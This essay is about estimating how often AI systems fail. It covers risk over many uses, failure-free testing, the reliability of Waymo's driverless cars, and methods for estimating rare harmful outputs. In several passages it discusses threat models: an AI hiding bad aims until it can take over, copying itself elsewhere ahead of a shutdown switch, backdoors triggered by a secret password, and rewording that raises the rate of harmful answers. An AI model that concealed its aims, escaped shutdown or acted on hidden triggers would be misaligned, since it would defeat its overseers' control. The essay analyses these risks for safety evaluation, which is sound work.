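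The average number of failures is one in both cases. The formula overstates the chance that something goes wrong with identical copies, and gives no hint of how big the failure would be. If one drastic act is a nuisance and a million simultaneous ones are a catastrophe, the identical copies are the more dangerous arrangement, even though they fail on far fewer mornings. (Separate safeguards that fail together are another matter, because there the correlation only hurts.)

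Correlation can also reduce the number of nines needed. If a trillion messages amounted to a billion different situations, each repeated a thousand times with the same outcome, there would effectively be a billion trials, and 99% safety would require eleven nines instead of fourteen. But to rely on this, a developer would have to know that the messages fall into so few situations.

However correlated the failures are, the total risk cannot exceed *np*, the average number of failures, because every run of uses with at least one failure adds at least one to the count. Fourteen nines of reliability per use is therefore enough for 99% safety over a trillion uses, if the system really is that reliable, and it may be more than necessary.

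### A failure rate that nobody knows

In practice *p* is uncertain, and putting its average into the formula can greatly overstate the total risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system never fails in the relevant way (*p* = 0) and a 50% chance that it fails once in a thousand uses (*p* = 0.001). The average rate is 0.0005, which over a million uses gives an average of 500 failures and a total risk of practically 100%. The true total risk is about 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the system never fails.

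| Uses | Total risk if we average the rate first | True total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 99.3% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 50% |

The right procedure is to calculate the total risk for each possible rate and then average the results. Averaging the rates first gives an answer that is either too high or the same, because the curve of total risk against *p* flattens as it nears 100%. Total risk cannot exceed 100%, so a very high rate raises the average rate proportionally more than it raises the average total risk.

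A 50% risk of catastrophe is still very high, but different measures would reduce it. If failures are survivable, 10,000 uses will almost certainly show which kind of system we have, because a faulty one would complete them all without a failure only about once in 22,000 attempts. If a failure would be catastrophic, the same test has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe.

The chance of a mistake in the engineers' reasoning limits how low the total risk can go. Suppose they are 99% sure that their design has twenty nines of reliability per use, but admit a 1% chance that a mistake leaves it with only six. Over a trillion uses, a design with six nines is practically certain to fail, so the total risk is about 1%. Improving the good case from twenty nines to thirty would barely change that, so they would do better to check their reasoning.

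### Risk that falls over the years

A constant 1% risk each year gives a total risk of 63% over a century and 99.3% over five centuries, and the total keeps approaching 100% after that. If the yearly risk stays above some fixed level, however low, Yampolskiy's safety machine will eventually fail.

But the yearly risk may fall. With risks *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on in successive years, the total is

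*R* = 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)(1 − *r*₃)…,

which never exceeds the sum *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the sum is 2%, and the total risk over the whole of the future is just under 2%. The decline has to be fast enough, though. A risk of 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third in the third and so on has a sum that grows for ever, and the total risk still approaches certainty. It does so extraordinarily slowly, reaching 5% after a century and 13% after a million years.

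So permanent safety requires the number of nines to keep rising, as it does by 0.3 a year in the halving example, but no single year needs infinitely many. Aviation's hundredfold cut in risk over 50 years is a fall of about 9% a year. If AI's yearly risk started at 1% and fell at that pace forever, the total risk would be about 11%.

However, aviation's figure is per passenger-kilometre, and a fall in the failure rate per use reduces the yearly total by less if use is growing. Pichai said that daily requests to Google's Gemini app had grown more than sevenfold in a year. With sevenfold growth, the failure rate per request has to fall by a factor of seven to keep the yearly risk constant. Halving the risk requires a factor of fourteen, or 1.15 extra nines of reliability per request in one year. Growth this fast can't continue indefinitely, but it happens while the systems are new. Each new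 model also has its own failure rate, which may be higher than its predecessor's.

### Inputs that somebody chose

So far, *p* has been the failure rate on inputs people ordinarily send. When attackers choose the inputs, the rate depends on their skill as well as on the system.

A system that handles five billion messages a day at nine nines of reliability fails five times a day. If one message in 100,000 comes from an attacker and one attack in a thousand succeeds, the 50,000 daily attempts add 50 failures. Reliability drops from nine nines to about eight, although the network hasn't changed. An attacker can also learn from near misses and publish an input that works. The failure rate for everyone who copies that input is then close to one until the developer fixes the fault.

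Yao argues that the AI itself can also search for failures. On this view, a highly capable system is a powerful optimiser, and if its objectives conflict with human values, it will seek out edge cases and exploit them, making every deployment a worst case. An average failure rate would then mean very little. But this argument assumes that the system's objectives are already wrong. A capable system with good aims could look for the same edge cases in order to avoid them, and its failure rate would fall as it became more capable. For highly capable systems, the number of failures depends less on which inputs they happen to receive than on their objectives.

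### One decisive trial

Some people who worry about superintelligence, of whom Yudkowsky is the best known, therefore think that counting uses is the wrong way to estimate the risk. On this view, nearly all the risk depends on whether the system's aims are right when it first becomes able to take over. If they are, its billions of later decisions turn out acceptably for that same reason. If they aren't, it takes control at the first good opportunity, and there are no later decisions to average with that one. The total risk is then about *q*, the probability that the aims are wrong, however large *n* is.

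This is an extreme version of the example of the unknown failure rate, in which the rate is either almost zero or almost one. For 99% safety, a developer needs 99% confidence in the system's aims instead of fourteen nines of reliability per use. That confidence may be harder to get than it seems, because a trillion ordinary messages only show how the system behaves when it has no chance of taking over. A patient system with bad aims would have behaved well in all of them.

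Critics of this view mostly accept that nobody can rehearse the moment when an AI system could first take over, but they think earlier experiments can still be useful. If AI systems start working against their operators well before they can succeed, developers can study the problem and test remedies in systems that are still too weak to do much damage. Machine learning also tends to progress without abrupt jumps, so the first system that could take over should resemble the one before it.

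The reply is that a great deal changes between the last safe experiment and real use. The systems become smarter than the people who check them, help to design their own successors and gain access to tools that no earlier version had. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six such changes come as a surprise and a set of safety methods has a 90% chance of surviving each. The methods survive all six with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%. A lot depends on whether the changes arrive together. If they come one at a time, and a failed method fails visibly, developers can repair it before the next change and the 53% no longer applies. But if a system can recognise that it isn't yet strong enough to act on its aims, and can hide them until it is, the repairs never happen. Gradual progress therefore helps only if bad aims show themselves early, which it doesn't guarantee.

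The formula for repeated trials still applies on this view, but with a much smaller *n*. Several companies are building such systems, and each will want to replace its first one. If twenty systems cross the threshold over the years, each with an independent 1% chance of bad aims, the total risk is 18%. Keeping the total to 1% requires 2 + log₁₀ 20, or 3.3 nines per system. This may be too pessimistic, because the first trustworthy superintelligence might protect people from the later ones, or because systems built with shared methods would tend to succeed or fail together. A developer who says that a model needs three nines and a critic who says it needs fourteen may agree about the danger but disagree about whether to count each model or each message as a trial.

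### Low stakes and high stakes

Most decisions that AI systems make need neither fourteen nines of reliability nor certainty about the system's aims. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes such decisions in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions and only average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. An AI that drafts replies to customer complaints is usually in this position. If it writes a bad reply, the company can apologise or give a refund, and the developer can train the system on the mistake.

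He also gives a formal version. Let *ρ* be the most that any single decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions that go by before the developer can retrain on the results, and *T* the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system to do almost as well as an aligned one, with a total shortfall that grows no faster than

*ρk*√*T*.

Since √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero. Suppose a decision can cost at most $10, retraining takes effect after 1,000 decisions, and the system makes a trillion decisions. Ignoring a constant factor, the bound is $10 × 1,000 × 1,000,000 = $10 billion, or one cent per decision. The system may still fail millions of times. Distribution shift also does limited harm here, because the system may do badly for a while after the inputs change, but then it adapts.

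If a single decision can destroy everything of value, then *ρ* alone is as large as everything at stake. The permitted shortfall is larger still, so the bound rules nothing out, and a good average gives no protection. Christiano calls this other half of the problem "handling catastrophes" and says that we don't quite know how to formulate it.

Christiano's bound has gaps even where the stakes are low. Mathematicians can prove it for convex problems, which are shaped like a single bowl, so going downhill always leads to the best answer. Neural networks are not convex, and Christiano only argues that something similar should hold for them. His argument also assumes that the developer can score every decision correctly, and he regards finding a good enough way to do this as the main difficulty. If people can't recognise bad decisions, retraining won't remove them, and the total risk can be high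 even though the stakes of each decision are low. He points out that things could then deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that humans don't understand, without any one decision being a disaster.

The definition depends as much on how the model is deployed as on the model itself. Christiano requires that no AI system be able to corrupt its own training quickly or seize control of resources from people. The same model might meet this condition when a person approves each of its suggestions, and violate it when it can run commands on thousands of servers. A developer who can't make a model more reliable can therefore sometimes deploy it in a way that requires less reliability. For example, a bank can reduce the loss from its AI system's worst decision, without changing the network, by capping the transfers the system can order and holding each one for a day so that staff can cancel it.

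## What failure-free testing can establish

A developer who can't lower the stakes of each decision has to show that the system rarely fails. The most direct way is to run it many times and look for failures. If there are none, a short calculation turns the number of runs into an upper limit on the failure rate.

### The rule of three

A system that fails with probability *p* on each trial has a chance of about e^(−*np*) of completing *n* independent trials without failing. To reject a failure rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence, we need so many trials that a system that bad would get through them only 5% of the time:

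e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln 20 ÷ *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*.

By the statisticians' rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below *p* takes about 3 ÷ *p* trials without a failure. A rate below one in a thousand takes three thousand trials, and a rate below one in a billion (nine nines of reliability) takes three billion. For 99% confidence, the number rises to about 4.6 ÷ *p*. If one failure occurs during the test, 95% confidence takes about 4.7 ÷ *p* trials.

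In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) applied the rule to the safety levels of IEC 61508. At the top level, a function in constant use needs 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years. A function that acts only on demand needs 30,000 failure-free demands, which is often feasible.

At 95% confidence, a system with a failure rate of exactly *p* has a 5% chance of passing the test. People often misread the 95% as the chance that a system that passes is good enough. Suppose that of every 100 systems developers submit for testing, one is nearly perfect and 99 have a failure rate of exactly *p*. About five of the 99 will pass by luck along with the good one, so about five out of six systems that pass will be bad.

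To get a probability about the system itself, we have to start from some belief about it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out the case of an observer with no prior opinion. After a time *t*₀ without failure, the chance of lasting a further time *t* is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

If the only evidence about a system is a test it completed without failing, there are even odds that it will run for as long again without a failure. A 99% chance of no failures requires a test 99 times as long as the period of use. For a chatbot that handles five billion messages a day, a failure-free test on three billion messages leaves only about one chance in 600 of a year without failures. An observer with good reason to think that the system may contain no faults can be far more optimistic, but that reason must come from something other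 than the test.

### What counts as a trial

The rule holds only if the trials come from the same population as real use, do not affect one another and reveal every failure, and if the system stays the same throughout. These conditions are unmet more often than engineers expect.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the example of programs with a hidden maintenance mode. A particular combination of inputs switches the mode on, and the program then stops doing its critical job. If that combination never occurred in the old installation but sometimes occurs in the new one, the program will sometimes fail there, however long it ran without failure before. A neural network may have many inputs like this, and nobody has a list of them.

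Hours of continuous operation are not independent trials, because a program that has got into a bad state in one hour is likely to fail in the next. One run from start-up to shutdown is a more reasonable trial. If a company had logs of 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, and each installation ran for a year between restarts, the logs would cover about 11,000 trials. Similarly, an AI agent that works on a project for a week has completed one trial, even if it took a million actions.

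Ladkin also argues that future runs would have to repeat exactly the inputs in the logs, which he considers implausible. That is stricter than the mathematics requires. A test can use inputs that never recur, provided someone shows that they come from the same population as future inputs, just as an opinion poll can predict an election without interviewing every voter.

Testing can also miss a failure that depends on a hidden condition. In another of Ladkin's examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Trials with the signal available would not have revealed this dependence, however many were run.

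### A million years of testing

For flight-control software, the rule of three requires an absurd amount of testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a program that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. This is ten times stricter than the American aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. At ten inputs a second, the program handles 360,000 inputs in a mission, so the highest acceptable failure rate per input is

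*p* = −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ÷ 360,000 ≈ 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵,

or 14.6 nines. A program that just meets this target fails once in ten billion hours on average. Testing more copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough.

| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

To claim the target with 95% confidence, the testers would need to run the test about three times as long without a failure. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies of a flight-control system.

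Software companies usually repair the faults they find, and statistical models of reliability growth use the pace of improvement to predict how reliable the repaired program is. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. The first failed on 98% of inputs after one repair and on 0.08% after six. From a fitted line, they estimated that each repair cut the failure rate by a factor of about four, so 23 repairs would reach the target. But by then the faults would be so rare that finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years on average. For the other five programs, the last repair would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates also depend on the trend continuing for eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data.

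Littlewood and Strigini explain that debugging slows down because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In data from a command-and-control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time between failures, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and testing can show whether it has only if the repaired program runs for a long time.

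Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a test takes a tenth of a second and the system acts once an hour, their target requires 32 years of testing. This falls to 1.3 years if the system acts once a day, and to 16 days if it acts once a month. They warn that systems that act rarely usually take longer over each action, and that checking whether an answer is right may take longer still. The exception was of little use to them because flight control can't act less often to make testing easier.

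### What other evidence adds

Engineers rarely rely on tests alone, so Littlewood and Strigini asked how much other evidence adds. A method's good track record adds little. If a method has succeeded in all *n* projects so far, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, or 1.1 nines, and even that assumes someone has confirmed that all ten products reached the required reliability.

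Engineers can also calculate a product's reliability from that of its parts. This works well for components that wear out, but a model based on the design inherits any mistakes in the design. Engineers can also improve a trusted product in small steps, but in some large programs repairs eventually became as likely to do harm as good. Proofs may contain errors, and they apply to a description of the product rather than the product itself. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining all this evidence supports a claim of somewhat higher reliability than any one kind alone, but does not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

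They accept that extremely reliable software exists. American telephone exchanges reportedly stayed within three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But they argue that nobody can know a new system is that reliable until it has been in use for a very long time. They also don't think regulators ask for too much, because even at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

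Regulators had responded to this problem in two ways. The aviation guidelines of the time set no numerical limit for software errors, because no available method could verify one, and asked for good engineering practice instead. British nuclear guidance told plant designers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever the evidence for it. The nuclear approach is safer because the rest of the plant must then provide any further reliability needed. An AI developer could adopt the same rule by assuming that its model fails at least once in 10,000 demands and designing the surrounding system to handle those failures.

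### Three billion trials in an afternoon and a night

Butler and Finelli's exception now covers a good deal of AI. A language model answers a query in seconds, and thousands of identical copies can run in parallel. At five billion messages a day, a chatbot handles three billion in about 14 hours. A trillion uses may require fourteen nines of reliability per message, which is still impractical to test. That would take 300 trillion messages, or 164 years at the same pace. If each trial costs a tenth of a cent, the smaller test costs $3 million and the larger one $300 billion.

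The number of trials therefore no longer limits tests of a short, self-contained task to showing a few nines of reliability. Anyone who claims that tests can't show more has to base that claim on the other conditions.

Failure-free testing assumes, among other things, that somebody notices every failure. A person who judges one answer a minute gets through about 120,000 in a working year, so three billion answers would take 25,000 years of work, and another AI model has to judge most of them. If that model misses nine failures out of ten at random, the test supports one fewer nine of reliability. If it misses every failure of some kind, such as a subtle flaw in computer code that neither model can detect, the test sets no limit on how often that kind occurs. False alarms are easier to handle, since one per million answers would leave 3,000 cases for people to check.

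Developers also keep changing their models. Retraining a network to correct one failure can alter its response to any input, so strictly speaking, the failure-free count starts again after every update. Repeating the test each time may be practical if it takes 14 hours and is automatic.

The hardest condition to meet is that tests resemble real use. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after minor changes in wording or format. A developer whose test questions are tidier than users' questions could therefore get the failure rate badly wrong. If a chatbot is already in use, its developer can address this by drawing test questions at random from real conversations. This doesn't work for new capabilities or for situations too dangerous to try.

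### The objection from distribution shift

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, centres on this last difficulty. Byrnes was responding to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had urged people worried about AI to adopt the safety practices of other engineering professions, starting with detailed specifications. Byrnes had worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. The instrument worked even though they couldn't test it there first.

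By his account, it worked because the engineers knew exactly what the instrument had to do and in what conditions, and had models that predicted its performance from the properties of its parts. They shook, heated and irradiated it to compare many measurements with the models' predictions, not just to see whether it passed. Once the predictions had matched the measurements, the engineers could trust the models for conditions that no laboratory could reproduce.

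Byrnes sees no equivalent for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could found and run an innovative company by itself. Nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a specification for a cloud computing business in 1994, because the idea did not yet exist. An AGI would likewise be valuable because it did things nobody had foreseen. Like Yudkowsky, Byrnes thinks such a system has to behave well the first time it could seize power, a situation that no test in a sealed environment can reproduce. He thinks this requires, at a minimum, good engineering practice, and that nobody yet knows how to apply it to AGI.

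Several readers replied that the problem is smaller than Byrnes suggests. One said that AI companies already write long specifications of how their models should behave, and that many people trust this experience over abstract arguments about the future. Another wanted high reliability on narrow tasks, such as 99.99% success at resisting certain kinds of hacking in a single model response. Byrnes compared that to designing a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. Such a car may be 99.99% reliable on the track but useless at high speed in cold rain. He accepted that language models can become very reliable in a given situation, but noted that after years of work nobody had made one that users could not trick into misbehaving.

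Other readers suggested specifying only what an AGI must not do, starting with the law. Byrnes answered that a clever system would find loopholes in the letter of any list, and that if it followed the spirit, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would be enough. Nobody knows how to ensure that a system follows either the letter or the spirit. A more practical suggestion was to apply reliability engineering to simple things around the AI, such as a switch that cuts the power to its data centre. Engineers can test such a switch thoroughly, but it only helps if somebody recognises the danger in time and the system hasn't already copied itself elsewhere.

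Byrnes also denies that gradual progress solves the problem. If a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, he says, it doesn't help to test one with a tenth of the yield and then one with a fifth. He is right if the tests show only that the atmosphere did not ignite. But small explosions also provide measurements that can confirm or refute a theory of the large one, as laboratory tests did for the solar probe. His argument shows that passing tests is not enough without a theory connecting the tests to actual use. It is strongest for very powerful autonomous systems and much weaker for a customer-service assistant, which can be tested on the same questions its customers ask.

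### 271 million miles without a driver

Self-driving cars are the best example of an AI system with a long public record of dangerous work. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far such cars would have to go to prove themselves. American roads then saw about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse takes

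3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

The robotaxi company Waymo had covered almost exactly that distance by June 2026, having driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It publishes its crash rates next to estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Nines per mile, Waymo | Nines per mile, human drivers |
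|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 8.0 | 6.7 |

The last row depends on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than expected, a 95% reduction, which implies that only about three occurred. With so few, the observed rate could be low by chance. The upper limit at 95% confidence is about 2.9 crashes per 100 million miles, or 7.5 nines per mile. That crash rate is still one-seventh of the human estimate. At 25 miles an hour, it is equivalent to about six nines per hour and, at ten decisions a second, nearly eleven nines per decision.

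The record doesn't yet settle the question about deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes one death in federal crash reports from June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was struck by another car. Assuming there were no other deaths, the upper limit on the death rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles if this one doesn't count against Waymo, slightly above Kalra and Paddock's standard, and 1.7 if it does.

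An independent study also found fewer crashes, though by a smaller margin. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted crashes that people would normally report to the police over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo had 1.28 per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Even for car crashes, which leave physical damage, counting failures took judgement, because the researchers had to decide which of 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles were serious enough to include. They kept 22%.

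Waymo's estimates for human drivers exclude freeways, where the company ran into trouble. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that California suspended Waymo's driverless freeway service in November 2026. On 5 November a car had driven into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the company then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over closed freeway lanes, after eleven incidents since the start of October, none of which caused an injury. A second recall concerned police hand signals, for which Waymo had already updated the software. The good record on city streets still stands, but it gave no limit on the failure rate at a freeway construction site. The updates also mean that future miles will test slightly different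 software.

Waymo describes its crash statistics as a check after deployment and uses a separate safety case to decide whether its cars are ready. It needed the separate case because it couldn't collect the miles without first putting the cars on the road. Deploying a system before those statistics exist is tolerable for cars, but not when failures could be catastrophic.

### Certificates based on samples

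Levy and Perl propose basing AI regulation on statistical testing. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which the system has to meet it. Then the developer or an outside assessor samples the system's behaviour and calculates an upper limit on its failure rate, without needing to see inside the network. The system passes if that limit is low enough, and has to pass again after any significant update. This would at least make the acceptable failure probability public, and others could repeat the test.

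For a network that classifies images, the procedure takes a picture that the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered versions, such as ones with added glare or noise. For each version, it records the network's highest confidence score for any wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical adjustment, the curve gives the probability that such a score crosses a set threshold. The procedure repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

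The method uses the bell curve to estimate failure rates without waiting for failures, but a few thousand scores are too few to confirm that the curve keeps its shape out to one case in a billion. Levy and Perl report that the method came within 1% of exact calculations on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. On text with random typing errors, where the scores did not follow a bell curve, it was off by at most 0.17 percentage points. That error is small for a system that is 90% or 99% reliable, but it is more than a million times larger than a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

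The margin for sampling error is an even bigger obstacle. Levy and Perl calculate it from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that holds for any distribution of results, and say that it lets a developer work out in advance how many samples a limit of 10⁻⁹ requires at 99% confidence. They do not give the number. The standard formula is

*n* = ln 100 ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸,

or 2.3 billion billion pictures, each with its own set of altered versions. The rule of three, in its 99% form, needs 4.6 billion. They do acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative.

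The worked example is an emergency braking system that must recognise pedestrians. It is a proof of concept with no measured failure rate. It uses aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but the procedure estimates a probability per altered picture. If the camera supplies ten pictures a second and each mistake counts as a failure, 10⁻⁹ per picture allows 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, or 4.4 nines. The procedure also starts from pictures the network already gets right, so it doesn't count pedestrians the network misses even without glare or noise.

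Levy and Perl acknowledge most of the limits on what a certificate would cover. It excludes deliberate attacks and conditions outside the agreed range, and random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. They expect more difficulty with language models than with cameras, because small changes to text don't behave like noise in a picture. Within those limits, a certificate could be useful for a braking system or a medical scanner, at the reliability that a feasible number of samples supports. But aviation is a weaker precedent than they suggest, because the guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote did not apply aviation's 10⁻⁹ limit to software errors.

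## Estimating failure rates too small to observe

If a system fails far less than once in *n* uses, *n* random trials will almost always show no failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that this result can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. To estimate such a rate, a tester has to choose the trials more cleverly or record more about each one than whether it passed.

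Wu and Hilton define the problem by a distribution of inputs, a model, and a yes-or-no test of the model's output. The task is to estimate how often an input drawn from that distribution makes the answer "yes". A computer must be able to draw the inputs and apply the test. This requirement is restrictive, but it still allows the test to use another language model, for example to check whether code contains bugs. The estimate then includes that model's mistakes.

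### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling means testing mostly on inputs that are likely to cause failures, then correcting for having done so. Suppose one message in 10,000 is in a rare dialect, and a chatbot fails on one in a hundred of those and on nothing else. Its failure rate is one in a million, so a thousand random messages would show no failures 99.9% of the time. A tester who suspects the dialect can do better:

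1. Build a test of 1,000 messages, half of them in the dialect. Dialect messages are now 5,000 times as common as in real use (0.5 ÷ 0.0001).
2. Run the test. About five of the 500 dialect messages fail.
3. Count each of these as 1/5,000 of a failure, to make up for the extra dialect messages.
4. Add up and divide by the number of messages: 5 × (1/5,000) ÷ 1,000 = 10⁻⁶.

Random testing would need about five million messages to produce five failures. In general, if an input *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in real use and *q*(*x*) in the test, each failure is weighted by *p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*). Averaged over many such tests, the estimate equals the true failure rate, provided the test can produce every input that causes a failure.

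A single test can still give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose the chatbot also fails on one ordinary message in 100,000. Its true failure rate is then 11 in a million, but only about one test in 200 will include such a failure among its 500 ordinary messages. That test will estimate the rate at about one in 500, while the other 199 will estimate it at about one in a million, eleven times too low.

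The method also gives a worse guarantee than random testing. By the rule of three, 500 ordinary messages without a failure show only that the failure rate on ordinary messages is below 0.6%, while 1,000 random messages without a failure would have shown a rate below 0.3%. Importance sampling improves the estimate by testing fewer of the messages on which the tester expects no failures, but a guarantee has to cover those messages too.

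Testers seldom know which inputs cause failures. Wu and Hilton automated the search for a simple kind of failure, in which a small language model gives one particular token its highest score. Their first method calculates how much each input token raises that score and makes the tokens that raise it more common, treating each position in the text separately. The second changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours high-scoring inputs, so it can also find tokens that raise the score only in combination. The first method worked better on smaller models and the second on larger ones.

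### Borrowing failures from an unsafe copy

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question safely a thousand times and harmfully the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without trying to get round the training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% got at least one harmful answer.

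To estimate such rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe copy of each model. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, on safe and unsafe examples. They then produced the copy by adding the average difference between the two sets to the activations as the model wrote, which made harmful answers much more likely. They weighted each harmful answer from the copy by the probability that the original model would have written it, divided by the probability that the copy would. The method can keep these ratios from varying too much by mixing the two models or switching to the original after the first few words.

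The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴. The comparison doesn't establish accuracy at much lower probabilities, because 10,000 samples can't measure a rate far below one in 10,000, and requests for which those samples included no harmful answers were left out. The paper also lists estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which nobody has checked by sampling.

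Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. An accurate estimate for one wording can therefore be almost useless for predicting the risk when another user words the same request differently.

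The method requires access to the model's weights and an automatic judge of harm, whose blind spots carry over to the estimate.

### Reading off a tail

Sometimes nobody can find an input that makes a model fail. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can work backwards. Finding an input that produces one particular code is hopeless, but estimating how often that code appears is easy because the codes behave as if random. Finding a failure would be similarly hard in a model trained to misbehave only when it sees a secret password.

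Activation extrapolation estimates the failure rate without searching for failures. It fits a distribution to numbers inside the network and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the model fails. In the simplest version, the tester records how far the bad output's score falls below the top score. Suppose this shortfall follows a bell curve with an average of ten points and a standard deviation of two. The model produces the bad output when the shortfall reaches zero, which is five standard deviations below the average. The tester can then estimate that this happens about once in 3.5 million runs, even if it has never happened in testing.

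A second version splits the activations just before the output into two parts, one of which lies along a direction that favours the bad output. It then assumes the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The independence assumption can be badly wrong. If each part is dangerous in one run out of 1,000 and failure requires both to be dangerous, independence implies a failure rate of one in a million. But if the second part is dangerous in one out of ten runs where the first is, the failure rate is one in 10,000.

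Wu and Hilton compared these two methods with their two forms of importance sampling on models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as Spanish words or hexadecimal digits, with each token drawn independently. For each model and kind of input, they chose 256 output tokens whose true rates, measured with 4.3 billion samples, were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best, followed by the method that recombines parts. The bell-curve method was barely better than using the same well-chosen estimate for every token.

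Before producing that ranking, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates, because many estimates were exactly zero and the scoring formula couldn't handle zeros. A developer couldn't make this adjustment, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, because the true rates are what the method is supposed to find.

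### Splitting one rare event into many common ones

Parulekar and Liu tried a different method, multilevel splitting, on the same models and tokens. If a tenth of all runs reach a first danger level, a tenth of those reach a second, and so on through nine levels, the probability of reaching the last is 0.1⁹, or 10⁻⁹. Each step is common enough to measure:

1. Start with, say, 1,000 runs and rank them by how close they come to failing.
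2. Keep the closest tenth and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again, and alter each copy slightly at random, without letting it fall below the level already reached.
4. Repeat until enough of the runs fail, then multiply the fractions that survived each round.

The random alterations must also keep the runs as varied as real ones at that level, or the fractions will be wrong. The method works only if the system approaches failure gradually. If a secret password triggers the failure and a nearly correct password has no effect, no run looks closer to failing than any other.

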